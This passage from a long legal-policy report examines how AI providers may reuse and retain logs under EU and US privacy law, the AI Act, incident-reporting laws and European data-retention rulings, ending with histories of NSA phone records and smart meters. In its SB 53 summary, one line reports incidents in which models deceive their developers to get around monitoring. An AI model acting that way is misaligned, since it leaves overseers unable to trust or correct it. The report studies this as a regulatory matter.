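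A recognised interest must still be weighed against people's rights. Britain has gone further since leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists detecting crime among the purposes that organisations may treat as compatible with the original one, so a British provider can skip much of the argument about how the two purposes are linked and what people would expect.

### The telecom billing rule

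Phone and internet companies face a stricter rule. The EU's 2002 e-privacy directive covers traffic data, the records of who communicated, when and for how long. According to a Debrecen Sun summary of the Court of Justice's case law, the directive prohibits storing such data in principle, so any retention is an exception. The court's rulings on blanket data retention also start from this principle.

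Under Article 6 of the directive, a company must erase traffic data or make it anonymous once it no longer needs the data to transmit the communication. It may keep what it needs for billing, but only while the customer can still challenge the bill or the company can still pursue payment. Staff may also use traffic data to detect fraud, which Recital 29 describes as unpaid use of the service. If this rule covered AI providers, they could search token counts for people using stolen keys but probably not for people planning cyberattacks.

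The rule probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot or API. It applies to electronic communications services, which EU telecom law divides into internet access, services that mainly carry signals, and services through which people communicate with one another. An AI provider relies on other companies to carry the signals, and it answers Dana's request itself instead of passing it to another person.

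The opposing argument seems weak. It relies on a recital in the telecom code that says communications involving companies can qualify if a natural person takes part on at least one side, as Dana does, but the same recital describes services that connect a limited number of natural persons. The argument would be much stronger for a group chat in which several colleagues talk to one another while an assistant processes their messages. The provider might then have to follow the telecom rule for the group chat and the GDPR alone for everything else, unless the chat is only a minor feature of another service.

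Another part of the directive applies to all websites and apps. A provider generally needs consent to run a script that reads information from Dana's device, unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service Dana requested. White reports that the Council wants to exempt readings that protect the security of the user's device. That exemption might cover a malware check on Dana's laptop, but perhaps not a device fingerprint intended to link suspicious accounts.

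### When the provider works for a business customer

The patients gave their details to a clinic, which is the controller. Larkfield handles the details for the clinic as a processor, which means it may use them only on the clinic's documented instructions. The AI provider is normally a processor too, working for Larkfield. If it uses the patients' details for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use under Article 28 of the GDPR. It then needs its own legal basis and owes duties directly to the patients.

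Larkfield can't authorise this alone, because the data isn't Larkfield's to give. Under 2022 guidance from CNIL, France's data protection regulator, a processor needs the controller's written permission for such reuse, and the controller must first check whether the particular reuse is compatible. A general permission for any future use isn't enough. The provider could therefore need an answer from every clinic whose patients appear in a prompt.

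Providers can argue that some monitoring is part of a processor's job, because Article 32 requires processors to keep personal data secure. Larkfield should want a search of sign-in records for an intruder, and the law already expects one. But a provider that scores Dana's prompt under its own usage policy has chosen both the purpose and the method, so it is probably a controller for that scoring, even if the contract calls it a processor.

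In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Commission's contract for Microsoft 365 didn't specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft would collect and for what purposes. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission made changes. An AI contract that allows the provider to use "service data" for "safety" would be open to the same objection.

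### Four reuses

The answers below assume that the provider named only the original purpose when it collected the records.

| New use | Personal data? | Original purpose | Compatible? | Legal basis | Limits on fields and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening token counts for misuse | Yes, if a count belongs to one person's key | Billing | Probably, for stolen or resold accounts; doubtful for guesses about a person's plans | Legitimate interests | Hourly totals for some weeks |
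| Using sign-in logs to oversee AI agents | Yes for staff; often not for an agent's own account | Account security | Probably, if the search excludes staff | Legitimate interests | Agents' credentials and permissions, until someone has reviewed any alarms |
| Training a detector on prompts kept for abuse monitoring | Yes, including the patients' data | Enforcing usage policies | Open | Legitimate interests, plus an Article 9 exception for health data | Selected prompts without names, until training and testing end |
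| Using rack power data to report computing | Rarely | Running the data centre | The question seldom arises | None if the data isn't personal; otherwise a reporting law or legitimate interests | Totals per job or customer |

*Token counts*

The provider has a good argument for checking whether someone has stolen or resold an account. Banks watch card payments for unusual spending, and Larkfield would probably be annoyed if its provider saw a sudden jump in usage and said nothing. The usage count reveals little, and the alternative may be reading prompts.

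Opponents can point to another example from the Article 29 Working Party, in which a department store uses loyalty-card records to predict which customers are pregnant. The father of a teenage girl learns of her pregnancy after baby advertisements arrive at the family home. Purchases that were trivial individually allowed the store to make a significant prediction. Token counts could also be used to predict something about a person, and a false flag may lead someone to read that person's prompts. The provider should count that reading as a consequence of the reuse.

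The provider has a stronger argument for reusing the log to check who controls an account than to guess what Dana is planning. Such a guess has little connection to billing, and a label such as "probable attacker" comes close to the data about criminal offences that Article 6(4) singles out for caution.

*Sign-in logs*

Companies keep security logs to detect unauthorized use of credentials. An AI agent using a leaked token is an example of such use, and in the Hugging Face incident the alert came from unusual identity-related calls. Security monitoring and AI oversight are so close in purpose here that a regulator might consider them the same.

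The risk is to the staff whose sign-ins are in the same log. Larkfield could buy a tool to watch its agents and then notice that it also shows which employees start late. Employees can't easily refuse, and the Working Party counts an imbalance of power as a reason for a stricter assessment. Larkfield can't always filter out the staff, because an agent that works under Dana's login leaves entries that look like Dana's. It can avoid most of these problems by giving every agent its own account. With separate accounts, the case for reuse is clearly stronger than the case against it.

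A provider must separately justify how long it keeps a log. Anthropic keeps its activity entries for six years, and a provider with the same policy would have to explain why agent oversight requires a six-year-old sign-in record.

*Prompts for training a detector*

The provider kept the prompts to enforce its usage policies, and a detector serves that purpose. The comparison with *Digi* is quite favourable, since testing and repairing a misuse filter resembles testing and repairing a database. It also helps the provider that the European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, mentions AI that detects fraud and improvements to threat detection as examples of possible legitimate interests in Opinion 28/2024. Customers may benefit too, because a better detector should flag fewer innocent people.

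The first objection concerns whose prompts the provider would need. Training a detector on obvious attacks and harmless recipes improves it little. The most useful training examples include innocent prompts that look like attacks, such as Dana's. Because a classifier wrongly flagged her prompt, Dana would contribute more to the training set than most customers.

Deletion is another difficulty. If Larkfield agreed to 30 days of storage, it wouldn't expect a copy to stay in a training set for two years, or fragments of its source code to remain in the detector's weights. Digi could have deleted its test database when the work was finished, but removing one company's code from a trained model is harder.

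The provider's argument is stronger for prompts from accounts that a reviewer has confirmed as abusive. The objections seem stronger when the prompts come from innocent business customers, unless the provider first removes personal details or trains on invented prompts that imitate the real ones. The provider should remove the patients' data in any case, because legitimate interests can't override the Article 9 ban. The Council's changes on sensitive data might loosen that ban, but they are still only a negotiating position.

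*Rack power data*

The GDPR rarely applies to power readings from a shared rack. If one person rents the whole machine, the readings are personal data for the host, which knows who the customer is. A regulator that receives only the readings may have no realistic way to identify the customer, and *EDPS v SRB* suggests that the readings then aren't personal data for the regulator. The host still needs a legal basis for sending them. It could rely on a legal obligation if a statute required the report, but a voluntary scheme would need another basis.

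### Promises, minimization and disclosure in US law

The United States has no general federal rule on purpose limitation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so whether a company may reuse data depends heavily on what it promised. In 2004 the FTC settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then changed its privacy policy and rented out data it had already collected. The settlement barred it from applying such changes to old data without customers' consent and made it give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

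In a more recent case, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, and also used them to target advertisements. In 2022 it agreed to pay a $150 million penalty, which the FTC could seek because Twitter had violated a 2011 order. A company's first deceptive practice often leads to an order without a fine.

In January 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to companies that provide AI models to businesses, and warned them to honour their commitments on customer data. A provider that promised to delete prompts after 30 days and then trained a detector on them would be an obvious target for enforcement. If it had clearly disclosed the training from the start, the FTC would have a much weaker case. In the EU, even with that disclosure, the provider would still have to show that the use was necessary.

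California comes closer to the European test. Under its Consumer Privacy Act, a business may use personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context. Under the state's regulations, this depends on what the consumer would reasonably expect, considering their relationship with the business, the kind of information and how clearly the business explained its purpose. The law has covered employees and business contacts since 2023, so it could protect someone in Dana's position.

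California gives service providers, roughly the equivalent of processors, more freedom than the GDPR does. They may use a business customer's data to detect security incidents and to protect against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity, even if the contract doesn't mention it. They may also use it internally, within limits, to improve their services. A Californian provider could rely on these exceptions to screen Larkfield's traffic and probably to train a detector, whereas an Irish provider would need the chain of permissions.

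Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to data processing since April 2026, starts from a stricter rule. A company may collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested. For sensitive data, including health data, the processing must be strictly necessary. These limits alone would make it difficult to keep prompts for safety research, but the act has an exception for detecting and responding to security incidents, fraud and illegal activity. It also doesn't protect people acting as employees, so it would give Dana little protection when she works for Larkfield, though it might protect her more if she used a chatbot at home.

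The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 mainly restricts disclosure and doesn't stop a provider from searching its own servers. It bars companies that offer communications services to the public, and some that offer storage or processing, from disclosing the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies. The exceptions include consent, protection of the provider's own rights or property, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury.

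Under the act, a provider may give metadata (customer records without content) to almost any private party, such as a university, but it may not volunteer those records to a government body without an exception or legal process. Companies that freely shared AI usage records with academics would therefore face few problems under this statute, but they would need firmer legal authority to share the same records with a federal AI regulator.

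Congress wrote the act long before chatbots, and how it applies to them is uncertain. The act protects contents held by a storage and processing service only if the provider doesn't have permission to read them for purposes other than storage and processing. A provider that reserves the right to train on prompts may therefore also weaken its customers' protection against disclosure. The provider could argue that a chatbot is a communications service, to which this condition doesn't apply, but the definition fits a conversation with a machine awkwardly.

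### Logging "just in case"

Privacy advocates can argue against keeping every prompt in case one matters later. Data minimization requires judging a log against its stated purpose, and a possible future investigation of an unknown person for an unknown reason is hardly a specific purpose. It would also justify almost any log, since no one can prove in advance that a record will be useless.

Providers can reasonably reply that the rule requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited. A log deleted after each session may be inadequate for finding attacks split across sessions, since Isak and Dressman's detector caught far more attacks when it combined a user's sessions. The same history could also help clear Dana.

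Britain's Information Commissioner's Office gives the example of an employer that records its workers' blood groups. The employer may hold this information for workers who do hazardous jobs, even though it hopes never to need it, because an accident is foreseeable. Holding it for office staff is likely to be excessive. By this reasoning, a provider could keep logs to prepare for a cyberattack that hasn't happened yet, but it would have to say which accounts, models or kinds of request carry the risk. It might keep prompts about software vulnerabilities for 30 days and delete those about wedding speeches at once.

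The provider could object that nobody can sort prompts so neatly in advance, because the wedding speech might turn out to be one step in an attack split across several prompts. This is the best argument for keeping everything for a while, but it doesn't limit how long, because it applies to 90 days as well as to 30.

Adequacy also depends on the purpose, so a provider can't use it to justify a broader purpose. After defining what it wants to detect, the provider still has to consider less intrusive methods. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice asked whether a company could reasonably achieve its legitimate interest just as effectively by other means. A provider may reject a compact risk score that misses half the attacks, but it has no good reason to keep the full text if the score works just as well.

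That makes the dispute largely about evidence, and the GDPR places the burden of proof on the controller. A provider that stores everyone's prompts for 30 days should therefore be able to show how that compares with storing them for shorter periods and with storing compact scores. Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet published this comparison.

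## Duties to keep logs and limits on blanket retention

The GDPR mostly restricts what a provider does with its logs. Other laws require companies to keep certain records or to report what they find. So far, legislators have given AI companies only fairly narrow duties of this kind. If a government required providers to store everyone's prompts, the closest precedents would be European rulings on phone and internet records.

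### What the EU AI Act requires systems to log

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. Dana's request to check a login page probably fits neither annex. But if Larkfield used the same model to rank job applicants, that hiring system would be high-risk.

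Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, which reproduces the text with the current dates, defines most of these events only by their purpose. The log must help people notice that the system has become risky or changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer (the organisation using it) monitor its operation.

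The article lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition by police. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, overstates the duty by presenting nearly the same list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. The maker of a hiring system, for example, has to decide for itself which events are relevant.

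Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If Larkfield ran its hiring system entirely on its own servers, it would have to keep the logs, and the company that sold the system might have none.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. AI inside regulated products has until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated these changes from the slower GDPR amendments so they would take effect before the original August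 deadline. Under Article 111(2), most systems already on the market by the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could run for years without the required logs.

Outside biometric identification, Article 12 doesn't expressly require a log to contain prompts, replies, network addresses, payment details or a model's reasoning, though some inputs may still be necessary. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the article, recommends a log that lets engineers look for faults by tracing unwanted behaviour to the inputs behind it and noticing drift, a gradual change in a system's data or performance.

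Such logs would sometimes expose deliberate misuse. Suppose a police officer uses face recognition to search for a former partner. If the system finds a match, the log contains the photo, the time and the name of whoever verified the result, which is good evidence for a disciplinary hearing. If it finds nothing, the minimum log contains only the time and the database, so a supervisor might never learn who the officer was searching for.

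The act's logging requirements would be much less useful against the cyberattacks and distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026. Most of those involved general-purpose models, which aren't high-risk systems merely because someone misuses them. The act also doesn't require anyone to combine logs from different customers, which is how providers find coordinated accounts.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs are inadequate even for the act's own aims. Many serious failures occur because people are unclear about who is responsible or human oversight breaks down, and a list of inputs and outputs doesn't show either problem. But recording these problems would mean watching employees more closely. For example, a log that showed whether a recruiter had really checked a rejection might also show how long the recruiter spent on every application.

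### What incident-reporting laws imply for logs

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with the same 72-hour limit, as de Mello Barreto notes in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025).

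Few cases of misuse would be reportable under SB 53, and the dating-app fraud would not be. Its definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers some cases of stolen model weights, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring.

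An incident report under SB 53 must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer needs dated records to provide these details, but SB 53 doesn't require it to store customers' prompts. The law's express retention rule requires a developer that blacks out part of a safety document before publishing it to keep the full version for five years.

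OpenAI's Hugging Face incident illustrates how the deadlines would work, whether or not it met either state's definition. Counting from the alert on July 19, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 22 and a 15-day one on August 3. Before each deadline, staff would have had to search logs going back more than two months, though these recorded OpenAI's own agents and not customers' prompts.

Illinois added an audit duty in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Having to undergo an audit doesn't in itself oblige a developer to store prompts. To check whether a company monitors for misuse, an auditor could look at alarm counts, test results and the records of decisions that followed.

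Reporting duties may also give companies a reason to look less carefully for incidents. California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and a company that keeps few records will discover few incidents. De Mello Barreto warns that a law that requires only reporting could discourage monitoring for this reason. Audits could partly correct this, since an auditor can ask which incidents a company would have noticed.

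### Child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse. The statute expressly does not require services to search for such material.

This law does require providers to retain content. Since 2024, a provider that files a report has had to preserve the report's contents for a year, up from 90 days. The duty arises from a particular report, so it gives the provider no reason to store anything from other customers.

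The exception also appears in zero data retention contracts. Even for customers with these contracts, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as potential abuse material for manual review and reporting. The law requires the reporting, but OpenAI chose to scan for the images. It also keeps "potential" material, a broader category than the "apparent" material it is legally required to report. If a clinic using Larkfield's software uploaded a photo of a child's rash, OpenAI's systems could flag the image and keep it until a reviewer recognised it as harmless. The exception mentions only images, so it doesn't justify keeping a suspicious prompt about computer security.

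### European limits on retaining communications data

The EU's 2006 Data Retention Directive required phone and internet companies to keep records about all their customers for between six months and two years. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* lists the required records, including the source, destination, time and duration of each communication and the location of mobile phones. The directive did not allow companies to keep the content of communications.

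The Irish company Digital Rights Ireland challenged Ireland's retention rules, and more than 11,000 people challenged Austria's. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) declared the Data Retention Directive invalid. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), the records taken together could reveal people's daily habits, movements and social relationships. The court ruled that retention must go no further than is strictly necessary, with clear limits on whose data companies keep, how long they keep it, and who may see it. *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025) lists the directive's other faults, including that it did not require approval before police saw the data and did not protect professional secrets.

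Many national retention laws remained in place. The day after the judgment, the phone company Tele2 told Sweden's regulator that it would stop retaining data and delete what it had. Swedish law required Tele2 to keep traffic and location data on every subscriber. In Britain, Tom Watson and two others challenged a law that let a minister order companies to keep communications data, again excluding content, for up to 12 months.

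In December 2016, the court held in both cases that a state can't impose general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. The CJEU's *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data* (2016) explains that the laws at issue made companies keep people's data without requiring any connection between those people and a threat to public security. A state may order targeted retention if objective evidence links particular people or places to serious crime. Police normally need approval from a court or independent body to see retained data, and may normally see only the data of people suspected of involvement in such crime.

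Several governments objected that the court had taken away a tool they needed against crime and threats to national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned French and Belgian laws, the court kept its general rule but added an exception. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), a state may order general retention when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit but is renewable, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

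Statewatch's *Bulk data interception retention judgments of the CJEU* argues that this exception turned the 2016 rule into "a mirage". Later events support part of this criticism. *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (Berthélémy and Lund, 2026) reports that retention for national security has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark.

The second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in 2024, concerned a French agency that had the network addresses of people suspected of illegally sharing copyrighted works online and wanted their names. The court allowed general retention of network addresses to investigate even ordinary offences, provided that the law guarantees a "genuinely watertight separation" between those addresses and other data. Without that separation, someone could combine the records into a detailed picture of a person's life.

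After these rulings, a state can require companies to keep some data about everyone:

| Data about everyone | Aim that can justify keeping it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Countering a serious threat to national security | A time-limited order, open to independent review |
| Network addresses | Fighting serious crime | A strictly necessary period |
| Network addresses in watertight separation from other data | Fighting any crime | Regular checks that the separation works |
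| Users' names and other identity data | Fighting any crime | No specific time limit |

These rules may soon loosen. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, gave an opinion on a Belgian law that lets telecom companies keep traffic and location data to fight fraud, malicious use and security breaches. The CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarizes his proposal to extend the watertight-separation approach to traffic and location data in general. He still found the Belgian law incompatible with EU law, partly because it required no such separation and partly because it let companies decide what to keep and for how long. The opinion isn't binding, and the judges had only begun their deliberations when he delivered it.

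Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups, object that the proposal would allow mass retention for ordinary policing. The EU's data protection authorities have also argued that the 2024 ruling can't justify retaining data more revealing than network addresses, according to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026).

The European Commission has been preparing a replacement for the 2006 directive. It planned to finish an impact assessment by March 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. González Vidal and Mildebrath found in July that the Commission had published neither, and that reservations from at least one influential member state had made the prospects less certain. Most governments favour retention periods of around a year.

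There is little evidence of how much blanket retention helps. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, cite a 2020 study in which police could not provide reliable figures on how often such data had decided a case. A study of 11 countries from 2000 to 2019 found that crime fell after governments introduced retention, but only after at least a year, and apparently because people felt watched rather than because police caught more offenders. Older figures suggest that long retention periods add relatively little. Around 70% of the data police requested was at most three months old, and 90% was at most six months old.

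### Would these limits apply to AI prompts?

If an EU country required AI providers to keep every prompt and reply for a year in case police needed them to investigate serious crime, the law would cover Dana, the two patients and millions of other people with no connection to crime. The court objected to such broad coverage in 2014 and 2016. Shortening the period to 30 days would reduce the intrusion but probably wouldn't make the retention targeted. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite Eurojust, the EU's judicial cooperation agency, for the view that a time limit alone doesn't meet the court's test.

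Prompts are also more sensitive than phone records. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the court accepted that the directive did not violate the essence of the right to privacy, partly because it excluded content. In *Schrems* (2015), the court held that a law giving authorities generalised access to the content of communications violates that essence. A law that required providers to keep prompts but let police see them only with a warrant would be less extreme than the kind described in *Schrems*, but still harder to defend than the retention laws the court has rejected.

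Access controls would be necessary but not sufficient, because the court treats retention and access as separate intrusions. A law that requires companies to store too much data would be invalid even if it had a strict warrant procedure.

A government would have a weak defence if it argued that these cases interpreted the e-privacy directive, which probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot. In 2020 the court applied the same limit to hosting services through Article 23 of the GDPR, and an AI provider that stores customers' conversations may well count as a hosting service. Even if it doesn't, a law that restricts GDPR rights still has to be necessary and proportionate.

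The analogy is much weaker for retention that a company chooses itself. The rulings limit what governments can order, so they don't directly prohibit Anthropic's 30-day rule, which has to satisfy the GDPR instead. Customers who dislike the rule can use another model, whereas a legal duty would apply to every provider. The analogy could become stronger if a government passed a law allowing providers to keep whatever they consider necessary for safety. Szpunar objected to that kind of discretion in the Belgian law.

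The possible benefits also differ. Police mostly use phone records to find out who committed a crime and who helped. An AI provider may see someone trying to build a weapon before anyone is hurt, and can refuse to help or close the account. This is a good argument for checking prompts quickly but a weaker one for storing them for a year, although an archive could help investigators work out what an attacker had learned.

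A government could instead claim that AI-assisted weapons threaten national security. The 2020 exception might then allow general retention of metadata, but the court has not extended it to content. A standing rule to retain all prompts would also be hard to present as a temporary response to a specific threat.

Even a looser rule based on Szpunar's opinion would fit AI oversight badly. Retention would be lawful only with a watertight separation that kept anyone from combining different kinds of data throughout the retention period. Providers couldn't then link accounts, which is the most important use of the retained data, because linking requires combining those kinds of data.

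The court has also limited automated searching. Under the 2020 ruling, a state may make telecom companies analyze everyone's traffic and location data only to counter a threat to national security. The analysis must have a time limit, and a person must review every positive result. The criteria must be specific, reliable and set in advance, which rules out models that keep learning from new traffic. A fixed classifier for a few dangerous requests might meet these requirements.

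States without general retention can use a "quick freeze", an order to preserve specific data after a suspicion arises. The AI equivalent would be to preserve an account's prompts after a warning sign, such as the risk score in the earlier example. Police object that a freeze is useless if the company has already deleted the data. The objection also applies to AI, but keeping prompts for a short period would reduce the problem without requiring companies to store a year of them.

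### The case for narrow mandated monitoring

De Mello Barreto argues that governments may be justified in requiring monitoring for the most serious risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. US providers can screen customers who have consented and alert the authorities in an emergency, but they have no clear duty to do so. A person banned by one company can also move to another that doesn't know about the ban. A legal duty could set a minimum standard for all providers and create a central place to report such cases.

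His model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires US banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974. The government still needed legal process to see the records, the rules covered specific kinds of transactions, and the records were clearly connected to law enforcement.

An AI version could require software to scan only for a short list of signs of catastrophic misuse. The law could set deletion dates, bar police from using the data for lesser crimes, and forbid providers to send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. It could also let users sue over improper access. De Mello Barreto suggests such a law might protect privacy better than the present arrangement, in which companies interpret their own policies and may give officials more than they have to.

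The comparison with child abuse reporting raises a constitutional problem. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and appeals courts have upheld the reporting duty because providers remain free not to search. A law that required scanning would remove that defence. Courts might also give prompts more protection than bank records. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court protected phone location records because they were revealing and comprehensive and their collection was inescapable. Prompts can be at least as revealing, but people choose to type them.

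The target is also harder to define. A bank can compare a transaction with a dollar amount, and images of child abuse are illegal whoever sends them, but a question about bird flu may come from a vaccine researcher. In the earlier example with 10 million accounts, if providers had to report every flag to the authorities, almost everyone they reported would be innocent. If they reported only after the more accurate second check, about half would still be innocent.

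The most defensible duty would require providers to check each request for a few defined dangers, store only the requests their software flags, and have a person review those before reporting anyone. Investigators would need a warrant to see more. This would intrude on privacy far less than keeping every prompt, but it would miss attackers who split their work into harmless-looking requests. To catch them, the law would have to make providers keep some history on customers whom nobody yet suspects.

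## How monitoring records gained new uses, and what restrained them

A legal limit on a log protects people only while companies and governments obey it and leave it in place. Most AI logs are too new to show how long such limits last. Phone bills, electricity meters, contact-tracing apps and roadside cameras have longer histories, and in each case somebody later wanted the records for another purpose.

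### What separates function creep from an open decision

*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep, a term scholars often use without defining it, as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity." The proper activity is roughly what people understand the system to be for. A change is transformative if the system comes to do a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if people don't notice it happening.

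Such a change can look like ordinary growth. An AI provider that searches its security log for stolen keys every hour instead of every day is expanding an existing use. If it searches the log to tell Larkfield's managers who works late, it has given the log a new use, even though the two searches may differ by only a line of code. Koops argues that people who call this "creep" are demanding the debate that nobody held when the use changed.

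By Koops's definition, a change that is decided openly isn't function creep. A parliament that debates a new use, votes on it and publishes the conditions may choose badly, but people can see the decision and oppose it.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects that definitions like this one treat creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect creep. The warning is useful to anyone designing a store of data, but it doesn't explain why some stores have acquired many new uses and others almost none.

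Monitoring records tend to gain new uses in a similar way. The records already exist for a reason that few people object to, and searching them takes far less effort than collecting new data. Then a crisis, a crime or a court order gives someone a reason to search them for something else, and no rule requires anyone to decide whether the new use is acceptable.

### Phone bills and the NSA

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Phone companies had created these records largely to bill their customers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, compares them to the entries on a phone bill, which show the date, time and length of each call and the numbers involved, but not what anyone said.

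At first the programme ran on the president's authority alone. From 2006 the government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. It persuaded a secret court that practically all phone records were relevant, arguing that analysts couldn't know in advance which ones they would need. Judges renewed the order about every 90 days. The public learned of it only in June 2013, when former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders.

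In December 2013, a presidential review group concluded that the programme "was not essential to preventing attacks", according to testimony to Congress by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Free Government Information, a site about public documents, reports that the oversight board recommended ending the programme. The board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

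In June 2015, Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower programme under the USA Freedom Act. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval for each target. It could then obtain the call records of the target's number and of every number in contact with it. Even so, if each number was in contact with 100 others, one target would give the NSA the call records of about 100 people, and those records would contain up to 10,000 more numbers.

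| Year | Targets | Call records received | Average per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | over 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | over 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | over 434 million | 39.5 million |

The figures come from the Director of National Intelligence's annual reports, and the averages are calculated from them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cautions that the totals include duplicates and numbers that businesses use for marketing. Even so, the records for 2018 covered more than 19 million different phone numbers, an average of about 1.7 million per target.

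The NSA's call records yielded very little. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* (Setzer, 2020) summarises the board's findings for 2015 to 2019. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports that cited the records, and only two of them gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The FBI used one to vet a person and decided no further action was necessary. The other concerned a phone number the authorities already knew, and led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

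The programme cost over $100 million in three years, or about $50 million for each report with new information, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The board also describes data errors that recurred after the NSA tried to fix them. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received under the 2015 law, because it had no authority to hold some of them and couldn't reliably separate those from the rest. It suspended the programme early in 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020.

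The trouble arose partly because companies had designed the records for their own business. An odd entry doesn't matter for billing as long as the customer's total is right, but an analyst tracing contacts may follow it to an unrelated person.

These figures measure what the phone records added to everything else the FBI had, under one particular law, so they don't show that phone metadata is useless. In the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report, two board members concluded that the programme was "not worth the candle", but their statement also allowed that a well-designed metadata programme with fewer statutory restrictions could succeed. Still, the agency ran the bulk version for over a decade before anyone outside the government could ask what it had achieved.

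### Electricity meters and suspected cannabis growers

A smart meter that records electricity use every 15 minutes gives a utility about 2,900 readings a month, compared with one from an old meter. The pattern can show when people sleep, cook or leave the house. Utilities want the detail so they can find power cuts quickly, charge different prices at different hours and send out fewer meter readers. Police can use the same data to look for the lamps that indoor cannabis growers run.

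Residents of Naperville, Illinois, sued over the smart meters before any police use was known. The city owns the electricity utility, stores the readings for up to three years and doesn't let customers opt out. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting the readings is a search under the Fourth Amendment. The judges compared it with a case in which police had pointed a heat sensor at a house to find grow lamps, and thought that meter data could reveal at least as much. They also rejected the city's argument that residents had voluntarily shared the data, because nobody accepts near-constant monitoring just by choosing to have electricity.

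But the judges found the search reasonable because utility staff collected the data to run the grid rather than to support prosecutions, and a city rule barred sharing it with police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the readings were taken more often or if police could get them more easily. Naperville shows that a court may rely heavily on such a rule, but the case did not test whether the rule would hold if police pressed for the data.

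In Sacramento, California, the police had been getting such data for more than a decade. The digital rights group EFF, whose lawyers represented the people who sued, says that several times a year police asked the Sacramento Municipal Utility District to search the records of all 650,000 customers for homes that used a lot of electricity. It says the utility's analysts also studied hourly readings for patterns they associated with growing cannabis, and passed on more than 33,000 tips.

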